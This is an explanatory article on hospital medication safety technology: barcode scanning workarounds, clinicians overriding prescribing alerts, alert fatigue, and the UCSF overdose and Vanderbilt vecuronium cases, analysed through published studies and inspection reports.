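Drugs that patients do not swallow pose practical problems for scanning. Patients often apply their own ointments and use their own inhalers, so the nurse may forget to scan them. The vial of powder for an infusion may have a barcode, while the bag the nurse mixes from it has none.

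Workaround rates were similar regardless of experience, at 60% for nurses with up to two years' experience and 63% for the rest. If workarounds came from ignorance of the procedure, newer nurses should have used more of them. The less experienced group included only 36 registered nurses, so experience could still have a moderate effect in either direction. Even so, training aimed at new staff seems unlikely to do much about a practice that their senior colleagues share.

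The barcode result needs even more caution. The team recorded only whether a hospital had barcodes on at least 99% of its drugs, and only the study's one teaching hospital did. The test therefore compared a single hospital with three others, and its interval runs from half the odds to three times the odds. The 2020 paper concludes that Dutch hospitals are doing enough to label their drugs, but the data fit the opposite conclusion nearly as well.

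### A Norwegian hospital where the barcodes were missing

In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion, blaming mostly hospital policies and equipment design. They observed 44 nurses on two wards of a 700-bed hospital, the first in Norway to introduce bedside barcode scanning.

Unlike the Dutch team, they recorded how many of each patient's drugs had a barcode as well as how many the nurse scanned. This makes it possible to separate drugs that nurses could have scanned but didn't from drugs that had no barcode.

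| | First ward | Second ward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs given | 447 | 437 | 884 |
| With a barcode | 373 | 315 | 688 |
| Scanned | 319 | 306 | 625 |
| Not scanned | 128 | 131 | 259 |
| Not scanned, no barcode | 74 | 122 | 196 |
| Not scanned, despite a barcode | 54 | 9 | 63 |

Of the 259 drugs that nurses did not scan, 196 (76%) had no barcode. Nurses scanned 91% of the drugs that had one. Scanning every barcode would have raised the overall scanning rate only from 71% to 78%, far below the 95% that the Leapfrog Group expects of American hospitals.

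A scanning rate alone doesn't show why drugs go unscanned. The two wards had almost the same rate, 71% and 70%. On the first ward, more than 40% of the unscanned drugs had a barcode. On the second, nurses scanned 97% of the drugs that had a barcode, so nearly all the unscanned drugs lacked one. A manager who saw only the two rates might send both wards the same reminder to scan, which would be almost useless on the second.

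Nurses scanned the wristbands of 90% of patients on the first ward and 71% on the second, although the second ward scanned drugs more often. Every patient is supposed to have a wristband, so missing drug labels cannot explain the lower rate. The scanners were cabled to a laptop on a bulky cart, and nurses often left the cart in the corridor when they had only one or two drugs to give.

The missing drug labels were partly the nurses' doing. At the Dutch hospitals, pharmacy technicians packed barcoded single doses, and most nurses received them in a tray for each patient. At the Norwegian hospital, nurses took drugs from ward stock, often a shift before the drugs were given, and had to print a label for any single dose that lacked one, which was tedious. Some left tablets unlabelled or put the label loose in the drawer, and some saved expired labels to avoid printing new ones. If a drug had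 no barcode at 8 a.m., a different nurse may have taken a shortcut the evening before. Patients' own medicines had no barcodes.

The Dutch study points to workload and the study by Mulac and colleagues points to labels, partly because each could detect only causes that varied and that it measured. Barcodes were plentiful in the Dutch hospitals, so differences in labelling could not explain much there. Mulac and colleagues did not compare shifts by the number of patients per nurse, so they could not have found a staffing effect, although nurses told them that they tended to stop using the scanner when the ward was busy.

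The studies also treated unlabelled drugs differently. Three of the four Dutch hospitals had an official procedure for selecting these drugs by hand, so nurses who used it were not deviating. In Norway, each missing label counted as a deviation.

Knowing what the observers were studying probably affected how nurses behaved too. The Norwegian observers told nurses the purpose of the study and got their written consent. Some nurses said they were scanning because someone was watching, and several admitted that they did not use the scanner every day. Nurses who are being watched will scan whatever they can, so the items they leave unscanned are mostly ones that could not be scanned. The 91% is therefore likely to be higher than on an ordinary day, and the share of failures due to missing barcodes is likely to be exaggerated. The hospital could not check, because its system provided neither override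 logs nor scanning statistics.

The two explanations are compatible. In their review, Kuitunen and colleagues found that unusable barcodes and a distracting work environment were both obstacles. A hospital with poor labels has to fix them first, because extra staff can't scan an unlabelled tablet. The Dutch results suggest that good labels are not enough, since nurses there scanned nothing for almost a quarter of doses.

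### Do the workarounds cause errors?

In the Dutch hospitals, errors were more common in doses given with a workaround. Van der Veen and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06, with a 95% interval of 2.49 to 3.78. If nurses made an error in 5% of doses given without a workaround, this ratio would imply errors in about 14% of doses given with one. A difference this large across so many doses is very unlikely to be due to chance.

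In 78% of the errors, the patient did not get a drug that the doctor had ordered. Another 8% involved a drug that nobody had ordered, and 6% a wrong dose. A missed dose can be serious, for example if the drug is an antibiotic or a blood thinner, but the study did not measure injuries. The students were supposed to step in if they noticed a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. This is only mildly reassuring, because they did not compare their notes with the orders until the round was over.

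The share of omissions is surprisingly high. IVTeam's *medication administration error research* summarizes an observational study of two other Dutch hospitals, where omissions made up 87 of 380 errors, or 23%. That study also counted 75 errors in handling drugs, whereas van der Veen and colleagues planned to exclude preparation errors because a scanner cannot prevent them. Without the handling errors, the share of omissions would still be only 29%.

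A skipped scan could plausibly cause a missed dose. Scanning the wristband opens the patient's record, which lists the doses due, and a nurse who works from memory or from the contents of a tray can overlook one of them. In the neonatal unit described earlier, most of the benefit of scanning came from fewer missed doses.

Sometimes, though, the omission and the workaround have the same cause. In Norway, 80 patients were due a drug that nobody had put in the cart. For 55 of them, the nurse worked around the problem by fetching the drug during the round. The other 25 went without it. Scanning would not have supplied the missing drugs.

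The study's definitions create a more serious problem. The protocol defines a workaround as an informal, temporary way of handling an exception to the normal workflow, but in practice it counts any deviation from the ward's written procedure. Its examples include a nurse who is interrupted and forgets a patient or gives a drug twice. Those are slips rather than workarounds, and since they are also errors, each would count as both a workaround and an error. The same would be true of every forgotten dose if the students recorded it as "nothing scanned". Omissions made up 78% of the errors, so this could inflate the odds ratio considerably. Repeating the analysis without omissions would show by how much.

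The broad definition could also pull the odds ratio down, because it includes harmless departures. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, propose a narrower test based on whether the workaround disables the check. They divide the check into four parts: confirming that the barcode belongs to this patient, using it to open the record, matching the drug to that record, and doing all this for one patient at a time, before giving the drug and with attention to any alerts. Skipping any part disables the check, but scanning a wristband that has come off does not if the nurse first confirms with the patient that the details on it are correct. The Dutch protocol counts scanning a loose wristband as a workaround whether or not the nurse confirms the details. If many of the 3,633 doses involved only harmless workarounds, the ones that disable the check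 must be more dangerous than the average suggests.

Workload is the most obvious rival explanation for any link between workarounds and errors, since a rushed nurse may both skip the scan and make mistakes that scanning had nothing to do with. The team planned to adjust for the hospital, ward, day, time of the round, type of drug, route and number of drugs per patient. The plan did not include the number of patients per nurse, which later turned out to be the strongest predictor of workarounds.

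The 2020 counts allow a rough estimate of how much that could matter. Shifts with six or more patients per nurse account for 61% of the doses with a workaround and 19% of those without. If workarounds were harmless and nurses made twice as many errors on those shifts, errors would be about 1.4 times as common in doses with a workaround as in doses without. For errors to be three times as common, nurses would have to make more than fifty times as many errors on the busier shifts, which is not credible. Staffing as the study measured it cannot explain the whole association. But it is a crude measure of pressure. A nurse with only four patients can still be under severe pressure for half an hour when one of them deteriorates, and nobody recorded those periods.

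The students are another possible source of bias. The same student recorded the workaround and then looked for the error, so a student who had just seen a nurse ignore the scanner might have searched harder for a mistake. This matters less for omissions than for most errors, especially those that require judging technique, because a dose on the printed list either reached the patient or did not.

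Skipping the check probably causes some errors. Studies of hospitals before and after they introduced scanners mostly found fewer errors afterwards, and the check can't prevent errors when nurses skip it. But the threefold odds ratio is a poor guide to how many errors a hospital would avoid by getting its nurses to scan. It is better evidence that doses given with a workaround are more likely to involve an error, whatever the reason.

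The 2020 paper proposes an experiment that would be more useful to hospitals, in which randomly chosen wards get pharmacy technicians whose only job is to give drugs. It acknowledges that this could be expensive and that technicians would know less about the patients. The trial would change both the workload and the number of workarounds, so it could not separate their effects, but it would show whether patients received the right drugs more often.

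## Prescribing alerts that clinicians override

The barcode check compares a drug with the doctor's order, so it can't catch a mistake in the order itself. To catch those mistakes, hospitals use software that compares each electronic prescription with the patient's record and warns the doctor if the two seem to conflict. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, even though they only have to read them and decide what to do, without fetching a scanner or finding a wristband.

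### How the software produces an alert

An alert starts with a rule, such as "warn if the patient has a recorded allergy to this drug". Hospitals can write their own rules or buy them. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, for example, gets its rules from a company called First Databank.

A doctor chooses a drug, a dose and a frequency. The software looks up the rules for that drug and checks them against the coded parts of the patient's record, such as allergies, other current prescriptions, age and recent kidney tests. If a rule applies, an alert appears on the screen, either when the doctor picks the drug or signs the order. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert. Some systems prompt the doctor for a reason for the override, and a common choice is "will monitor".

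Many alerts are pointless because the software lacks information the doctor has. In Boston's intensive care units, doctors often overrode allergy alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol). In nine cases out of ten, the patient's recorded allergy was to a pill that combined acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, and the other drug may have caused the reaction. Doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another got a warning about giving both, because the software still counted the old one as active. Doctors who ordered potassium for a patient with kidney injury got a warning even if the kidneys were recovering.

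### A rare danger and an imperfect rule

Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders, of which 20 would seriously endanger the patient. A rule that catches 90% of the dangerous orders and also flags 5% of the safe ones would produce 18 correct alerts and 499 false ones, so 3.5% of the alerts would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert, and *f* the share of safe orders that trigger one, then

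share of alerts that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, *f* affects the share of correct alerts much more than *s* does. Catching all 20 dangerous orders would raise that share only from 3.5% to 3.9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 6.7%.

A doctor who dismissed all 517 alerts unread would be right 96.5% of the time but would let through every dangerous order that the rule had caught. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to warnings when most of them need no action, is hard to argue people out of because they know from experience that the next alert probably needs no action. The same arithmetic applies to any warning about something rare, including an infusion pump's dose alert or an AI agent's request for permission to run a command.

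It also means that a rule that misses more dangerous orders can protect patients better. Suppose a stricter rule catches only 16 of the 20 dangerous orders but triggers an alert for just 1% of the safe ones. Doctors see about 116 alerts, and about one in seven is correct. If they act on 30% of the correct alerts under the first rule and 60% under the second, the first rule stops about five dangerous orders and the second stops nearly ten. The 30% and 60% are invented, and experiments would need to test whether doctors' attention recovers that much.

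The 3.5% in the example is not far from what researchers have found for some real alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covers a hospital system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 orders between August 2019 and June 2020. Reviewers read the records behind 382 of the alerts and judged 28, or 7.3%, to be clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts among all the hospital's alerts was probably higher.

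### How often the override is right

An override rate doesn't show whether doctors are ignoring good or bad advice. To find out, researchers review patients' records for a sample of overrides and judge each override against criteria set in advance. They call an override appropriate if the doctor had a good reason to go ahead, such as the patient having taken the drug before without trouble.

Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatients and then for inpatients. Adrian Wong and colleagues did it for six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered only warnings about drug interactions, in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals.

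| Study | Alerts | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji and colleagues, outpatients | 157,483 | 52.6% | 53% of 600 |
| Nanji and colleagues, inpatients | Three years at a 793-bed hospital | 73.3% | About 60% |
| Wong and colleagues, intensive care | 24,231 | 88.5% | 81.6% of 2,448 |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | 24,849 | 60% | 68.2% of 496 |

The last row may make doctors look worse than they are, because the researchers took their 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. The studies also can't be used to rank hospitals, since each used its own mix of alerts and its own criteria. The inpatient study covered nearly 340,000 overrides, but they came from an older, home-grown system, according to *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's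 patient safety site.

High override rates are also a problem outside the United States. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards at an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of alert. In Nanji and colleagues' study, outpatient doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The allergy alerts were mostly useless, while doctors were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, and a hospital couldn't tell this from override rates alone.

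Among inpatients, the gap was wider still. Reviewers approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 2% of overrides of kidney alerts.

The category "kidney alerts" is too broad to help a hospital decide which alerts to keep. In the Boston intensive care units, most overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, because half of them concerned potassium and magnesium, which the hospital's previous software had not warned about. Doctors there accepted about 98% of alerts about drugs that old people should not take, and when they did override one, reviewers usually thought the override was wrong. Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors took these alerts seriously because the alerts were the most specific to the patient.

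### Harm after an override

Wong and colleagues also looked for injuries. In an earlier retrospective study, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), they had reviewed more than 47,000 overrides and found the vast majority appropriate and harmless. They identified only seven injuries from drugs in their sample, too few to support much of a conclusion.

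The later study followed patients from July 2016 to April 2017. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, and reviewers who did not know whether an override had been appropriate found 56 definite or possible injuries. The rate of these injuries was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of such an injury were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one.

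This suggests that the overrides reviewers judged to be bad were in fact more dangerous. But the sixfold figure is rough. The paper's 95% interval, 4.6 to 7.7, is too narrow for 56 events, and only four of the 56 were definitely due to the drug. In 36 cases, what counted as the injury was a long QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that shows on a heart trace and can lead to a fatal rhythm but usually doesn't. One patient who already had a long QT interval had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone, and died a few days later. Reviewers thought the drug might have contributed.

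The two rates also imply that only about 13 of the 56 injuries followed an inappropriate override. The other 43 or so followed overrides that the reviewers agreed with, because those were far more common. Patients sometimes need a risky drug, and it can harm them even when the doctor had good reasons to prescribe it. If doctors had obeyed every alert they wrongly overrode, they would have prevented at most a quarter of the injuries in this study.

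### Why attention falls

People usually attribute alert fatigue to either overload or desensitization. In overload, clinicians get so many alerts that they lack the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. In desensitization, they stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital that believes the first explanation should cut useless alerts, while one that believes the second might redesign old alerts to look new.

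Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as flu shots and diabetes tests.

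Clinicians accepted under 1% of the drug alerts, too few for the researchers to learn much about what lowered acceptance. The doctors in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* accepted 40%. Their practices had already screened out many of the unimportant interaction warnings, which probably explains part of the difference.

The reminders were more informative because the typical clinician accepted about a fifth of them. The acceptance rate fell by 30% for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

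If acceptance falls by 30% with each added reminder, an extra reminder can be counterproductive. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would act on 0.56 per visit. With five, the clinician would act on 0.49. If the added reminders cause the fall, clinics that add a fourth reminder will deliver less of the care that the reminders recommend.

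Repeated reminders may not cause clinicians to ignore them, because the effect could also run the other way. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a missing flu shot, it comes back at the next visit. Clinicians who ignore reminders will therefore see more of them, and more repeats, whether or not repetition affects their attention. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with each other and did not change anyone's reminders, so they could not separate the two effects.

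Repeated alerts seem to be of little use. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. This may be sensible, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from the same warning at each renewal. But out of habit, the doctor would also override the alert if the patient's condition had changed.

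The study found no effect of workload, but this may not contradict the Dutch finding that nurses with more patients used more workarounds, because the two studies measured workload differently. Ancker and colleagues counted patients and visits per year, so a part-time doctor with a busy clinic every Tuesday would count as having a light workload. The Dutch team counted patients per nurse on a single shift, which is closer to the pressure a person feels when deciding whether to skip a step. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

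They also found no sign of desensitization. They followed six new reminders from the month the clinics introduced them, and only acceptance of the flu shot reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the shot elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier experiment that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The test also couldn't detect whether clinicians were already desensitized to reminders in general. They were getting thousands a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to pop-ups long before the new ones were introduced.

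Timing matters too. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, reports that staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in New York appeared at that same moment. One person in the interview study said they did not have alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

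### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

In 2013, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, 39 times the correct dose of an antibiotic. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine there, later wrote a book about it. In the UCSF interview *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said the hospital had "the best computer system that money can buy".

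Garcia took Septra regularly and was supposed to get one 160 mg tablet. Wachter explains in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that the doctor did not realize the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. So the software multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) gives the result as 38.5 tablets, which implies a weight of about 38.5 kg and a dose of 6,160 mg.

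The system warned the doctor and then the pharmacist that this was an overdose, and both clicked past the alert. According to Wachter, the hospital's doctors got 30,000 of these alerts in a typical month, and its pharmacists got 160,000, which is more than 5,000 a day for the pharmacists alone. Seegert adds that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one. A warning about a dose slightly above the usual limit would have looked much like this one.

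The order then went to the hospital's automated pharmacy, which packed the tablets in sealed, barcoded wrappers. The nurse on the ward, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked large. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the first tablet instead. The screen confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study. He swallowed all the tablets, and hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

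Unlike many of the nurses in the earlier studies, Levitt scanned the drug and read the screen without working around either step. The scan could only confirm that the tablets matched the order, but she took it as confirmation that the order made sense, and trusted it over the evidence of half a cup of pills. Wachter attributes her decision to people deferring to technology because "we’ve gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

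The doctor and the pharmacist made nearly the opposite mistake by trusting the computer too little when it disagreed with them. Staff had learned from experience to dismiss the hospital's alerts, which were usually wrong, and to believe the scanner, which was usually right.

Each person could also reasonably assume that someone else had checked the order. The pharmacist saw an order that a doctor had confirmed, and the nurse saw one that had passed both of them. Seegert reports that the hospital has since changed its software and procedures, and that Wachter wants staff to feel they can stop the process when something looks wrong without seeming incompetent. He still thinks hospitals are much safer with computers than without them.

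Bedside monitor alarms are an even more extreme case. UCSF's intensive care monitors produced 2.5 million alerts a month, and Wachter says one sounded every six or seven minutes. When he asked a nurse how anyone could tell that a patient was in trouble, the nurse answered, "Silence." *Alert Fatigue*, a primer, describes a 2014 study of 66 intensive care beds that found more than 2 million alerts in a month and 187 warnings per patient per day. The 187 presumably includes only audible alerts, since 2 million a month would be about 1,000 per bed per day. Wearable monitors are now bringing the problem to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review from March 2026, found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some studies, staff had deliberately disabled the alarms.

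### Removing alerts

The obvious remedy is to turn off the useless alerts. Wachter proposes that hospitals review them one by one and drop any that people always dismiss. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes a children's hospital where doctors overlooked a relevant warning because it appeared among many irrelevant ones. The patient received a drug that caused a potentially lethal reaction, but the hospital caught the mistake in time. A team of pharmacists, doctors and other staff then reviewed what triggered the alerts and switched off those they considered unnecessary.

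Removing irrelevant alerts seems to help, but less than one might hope. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. The share of alerts they responded to doubled from 7% to 14%, but they still dismissed most of them.

Hospitals can also easily lose the benefit of tailored alerts. Brigham and Women's had spent years tailoring the alerts in its own software. When it switched to a commercial system in May 2015, it lost that tailoring and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

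Reviewing thousands of rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. They train a machine-learning filter on past alerts, the patients involved and how prescribers responded. The filter then predicts which new alerts the prescriber will dismiss, and the system hides them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have found this feasible. They have found the same for two simpler ideas, grading alerts by severity and requiring a written reason to override the most serious ones.

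Reducing the number of alerts is easy, but choosing what the filter should learn from is hard. In Nanji and colleagues' study, outpatient doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, so a filter trained only on their behavior would have hidden both. That would have been right for most of the allergy alerts, but seven out of eight overrides of kidney alerts were mistakes, and doctors would no longer have had a chance to notice them.

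A safer filter would learn from reviewers' judgments of whether each override was appropriate, or from what happened to the patient. Those data are much scarcer. Wong and colleagues needed two pharmacists to review 2,448 overrides, and the 56 injuries were too few for a program to learn much from.

Filtering by category carries a similar risk even when people do it. In the Boston study, reviewers approved of 89% of overrides where the drug matched a recorded allergy, but only 69% where the allergy could be life-threatening. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from just 29 overrides. Still, a hospital that turned off all its allergy alerts because reviewers approved of most overrides would lose some that doctors need.

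### Making alerts harder to pass

A hospital can instead keep the important alerts and make them hard to dismiss. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this for one dangerous combination, the blood thinner warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that Garcia received. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

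The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. If a clinician in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the software blocked the order. The clinician could override this block, which the researchers called a "nearly hard stop", only by certifying in a deliberately inconvenient way that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians in the control group got the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist intervened.

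The new alert seemed so obviously beneficial that the university's ethics board at first refused to approve the trial, because it thought withholding the alert from the control group would be wrong.

The block made clinicians much more likely to give up the order. They did so after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the first group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group. But the ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the first group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days.

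Accounts differ on whether putting the alert in place harmed anyone. According to Penn Medicine's announcement, none of the four patients came to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people".

The trial's measure of success did not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. It counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a patient who urgently needed the antibiotic and got it three days later counted as a success. The trial also did not establish how many patients the block saved from bleeding. Had clinicians in the first group responded like the control group, they would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111, so the block stopped roughly 85 more. Whether that was worth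 four delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, and how badly.

Strom had chosen the combination because it is almost always a bad idea, but exceptions turned up within six months. A soft stop leaves these exceptions to the doctor's judgment, but also lets through most of the mistakes. With a hard stop, treatment is delayed unless someone is available to make the exception quickly, including at night and on weekends.

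After the trial, the university's hospitals kept the pharmacist's call, which had changed few orders in the control group. About 300 patients a year there continued to receive both drugs. Strom said the combination was warranted for some of them, including some patients with HIV.

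## The Vanderbilt death of 2017: a cabinet override in routine use

After a pharmacist approves an order, the nurse still has to pick up the right drug. In most American hospitals, it comes from an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled drug cupboard on the ward. *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* (Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) reports that cabinets were the main way of distributing regular doses at 86.1% of the hospitals that responded in 2023.

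Normally, the nurse selects a patient and the cabinet lists only the drugs a pharmacist has approved for that person. In an emergency there may be no time for this review, so the nurse can override the cabinet. This opens a much longer list, including drugs nobody has ordered for the patient.

On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used a cabinet override to get a sedative for 75-year-old Charlene Murphey. She took out a paralytic by mistake, and Murphey died that night. Prosecutors later called the override reckless. Vaught said nurses at the hospital used overrides every day.

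### From the order to the emergency call

The most detailed account is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The inspectors interviewed the staff involved and examined the cabinet's log.

Murphey had come in on December 24 with bleeding in the brain and was well enough to leave intensive care. She was in radiology for a full-body scan when she asked for something to calm her claustrophobia. The radiology nurses did not want to give a sedative because she would need monitoring. A technician recalled that Murphey's own nurse said monitoring was unnecessary and offered to send someone. That nurse was covering for a colleague at lunch, so Vaught went. Vaught was the ward's "help-all" nurse that day. She was training a new nurse and was already on her way to the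 emergency department to test a patient's swallowing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | The cabinet's log shows a doctor's order for Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam |
| 2:49 p.m. | A pharmacist verifies the order, and the drug becomes available under Murphey's name |
| 2:59 p.m. | Vaught takes vecuronium, a paralytic, from the intensive care cabinet by override |
| Shortly after 3 p.m. | Vaught injects it in radiology and leaves (nobody recorded the time) |
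| 3:29 p.m. | Staff call the emergency team to radiology |
| 1:07 a.m. | Murphey dies, ten minutes after doctors take her off the ventilator |

Vaught first searched under Murphey's name. She typed "VE" for Versed and got no results, because the cabinet searched by generic name (midazolam) unless the user changed a setting. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list, which was vecuronium. Doctors give vecuronium to patients on ventilators. A patient who gets it without a ventilator stops breathing while still conscious.

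Vaught was talking to the trainee while she searched. The screen showed a warning that the drug was not on Murphey's profile, and a red box with a notice that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial contained a powder, although Versed is sold only as a liquid. Vaught turned the vial over to read how to dissolve the powder and never checked the name on the front. She missed the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT" on the red cap.

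A barcode scan would have shown that vecuronium did not match any order for Murphey, but radiology had no scanner. *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a report that the Florida hospital system UF Health wrote for its own staff, describes Vaught looking for one. Vanderbilt was installing scanners department by department, and radiology was next.

Vaught injected what she thought was 1 mg of Versed and left for the emergency department. A technician could see Murphey on a camera and thought her eyes were closed because of the light, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. By the time a transporter found her unresponsive, she had probably been unmonitored for about 25 minutes.

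Staff restarted Murphey's heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Back on the ward, Murphey's nurse looked at the vial and told Vaught that it wasn't Versed. Vaught immediately told Murphey's doctors what she had given and filed an incident report that afternoon.

### The nurse's lapses and the conditions around her

Vaught's worst lapse was not reading the label on the front of the vial. She would have caught the mistake if she had, whatever the cabinet had shown her. She also mixed the drug from a powder, although the sedative she meant to give comes as a liquid. According to ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), she said she thought the hospital had bought a substitute during the shortages after Hurricane Maria. After injecting what she believed was a sedative, she left Murphey alone. Staying would not have prevented the error, but she would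 have seen Murphey stop breathing.

Vaught deliberately worked around the cabinet's controls by overriding them, but she chose vecuronium by mistake, a slip like picking up the wrong syringe.

The hospital's arrangements made the slip easy. In ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular Blocker Event*, published in January 2019, the organization identified several:

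- The doctor could order by a brand name that was no longer on sale, while the cabinet searched by generic name.
- Two letters were enough to bring up a list of drugs.
- The hospital classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug, but a nurse could take it out by override with no special precautions.
- The drug policy did not specify how to monitor a patient after an injection, and sedatives like Versed were not on the high-alert list.

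Before Murphey's death, ISMP had received reports of nurses who typed "VE" for Versed and took out vecuronium, and in 2016 it had urged hospitals to store paralytics more safely.

The empty search result matters most for understanding the override. The pharmacist had approved the drug ten minutes earlier, so Vaught could have withdrawn it without an override by searching for midazolam. An empty list suggests that the nurse has searched for the wrong thing if the hospital's cabinets usually work, but it looks like another delay if orders are often slow to appear. Similarly, the nurse and pharmacist who gave a patient dialysis concentrate mistook a correct warning for an ordinary barcode fault.

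Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from its override list in early 2018 but left rocuronium, another paralytic, available. In November 2018 an inspector watched a pharmacist type "RO", select rocuronium and open the drawer. Managers said that doctors need the drug at once when they put a breathing tube into a failing patient, and that the harm from a delay could outweigh the risk of a mix-up. They added that rocuronium is a generic name, so a search for it would find the right drug.

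The argument about delay has some force, since the hard stop on warfarin orders in Philadelphia had delayed drugs that patients needed. But ISMP's recommendations would have kept paralytics available in an emergency. It wanted hospitals to keep them in a sealed intubation kit and to have the cabinet display a prompt asking whether the patient was on a ventilator. Either measure would have given a nurse fetching a sedative for an anxious patient good reason to stop.

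### Whether nurses had instructions to override

Vanderbilt introduced a new electronic records system from Epic in November 2017. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*, Vaught's lawyer argued that the records system, the cabinets and the pharmacy were not communicating in time, which caused long delays. Vaught told the state nursing board in 2021 that the hospital had instructed nurses to use overrides to get past the delays, and that nurses "couldn't get a bag of fluids" otherwise. She testified that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days (Michigan Public, 2022).

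Other witnesses supported part of this. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse whom the prosecution called, testified that all the hospital's nurses were experiencing delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator in the neurological intensive care unit, also said that overrides were common, according to Advisory Board (2022). But Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety officer, testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before Murphey's death. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that nurses widely used overrides to get past delays.

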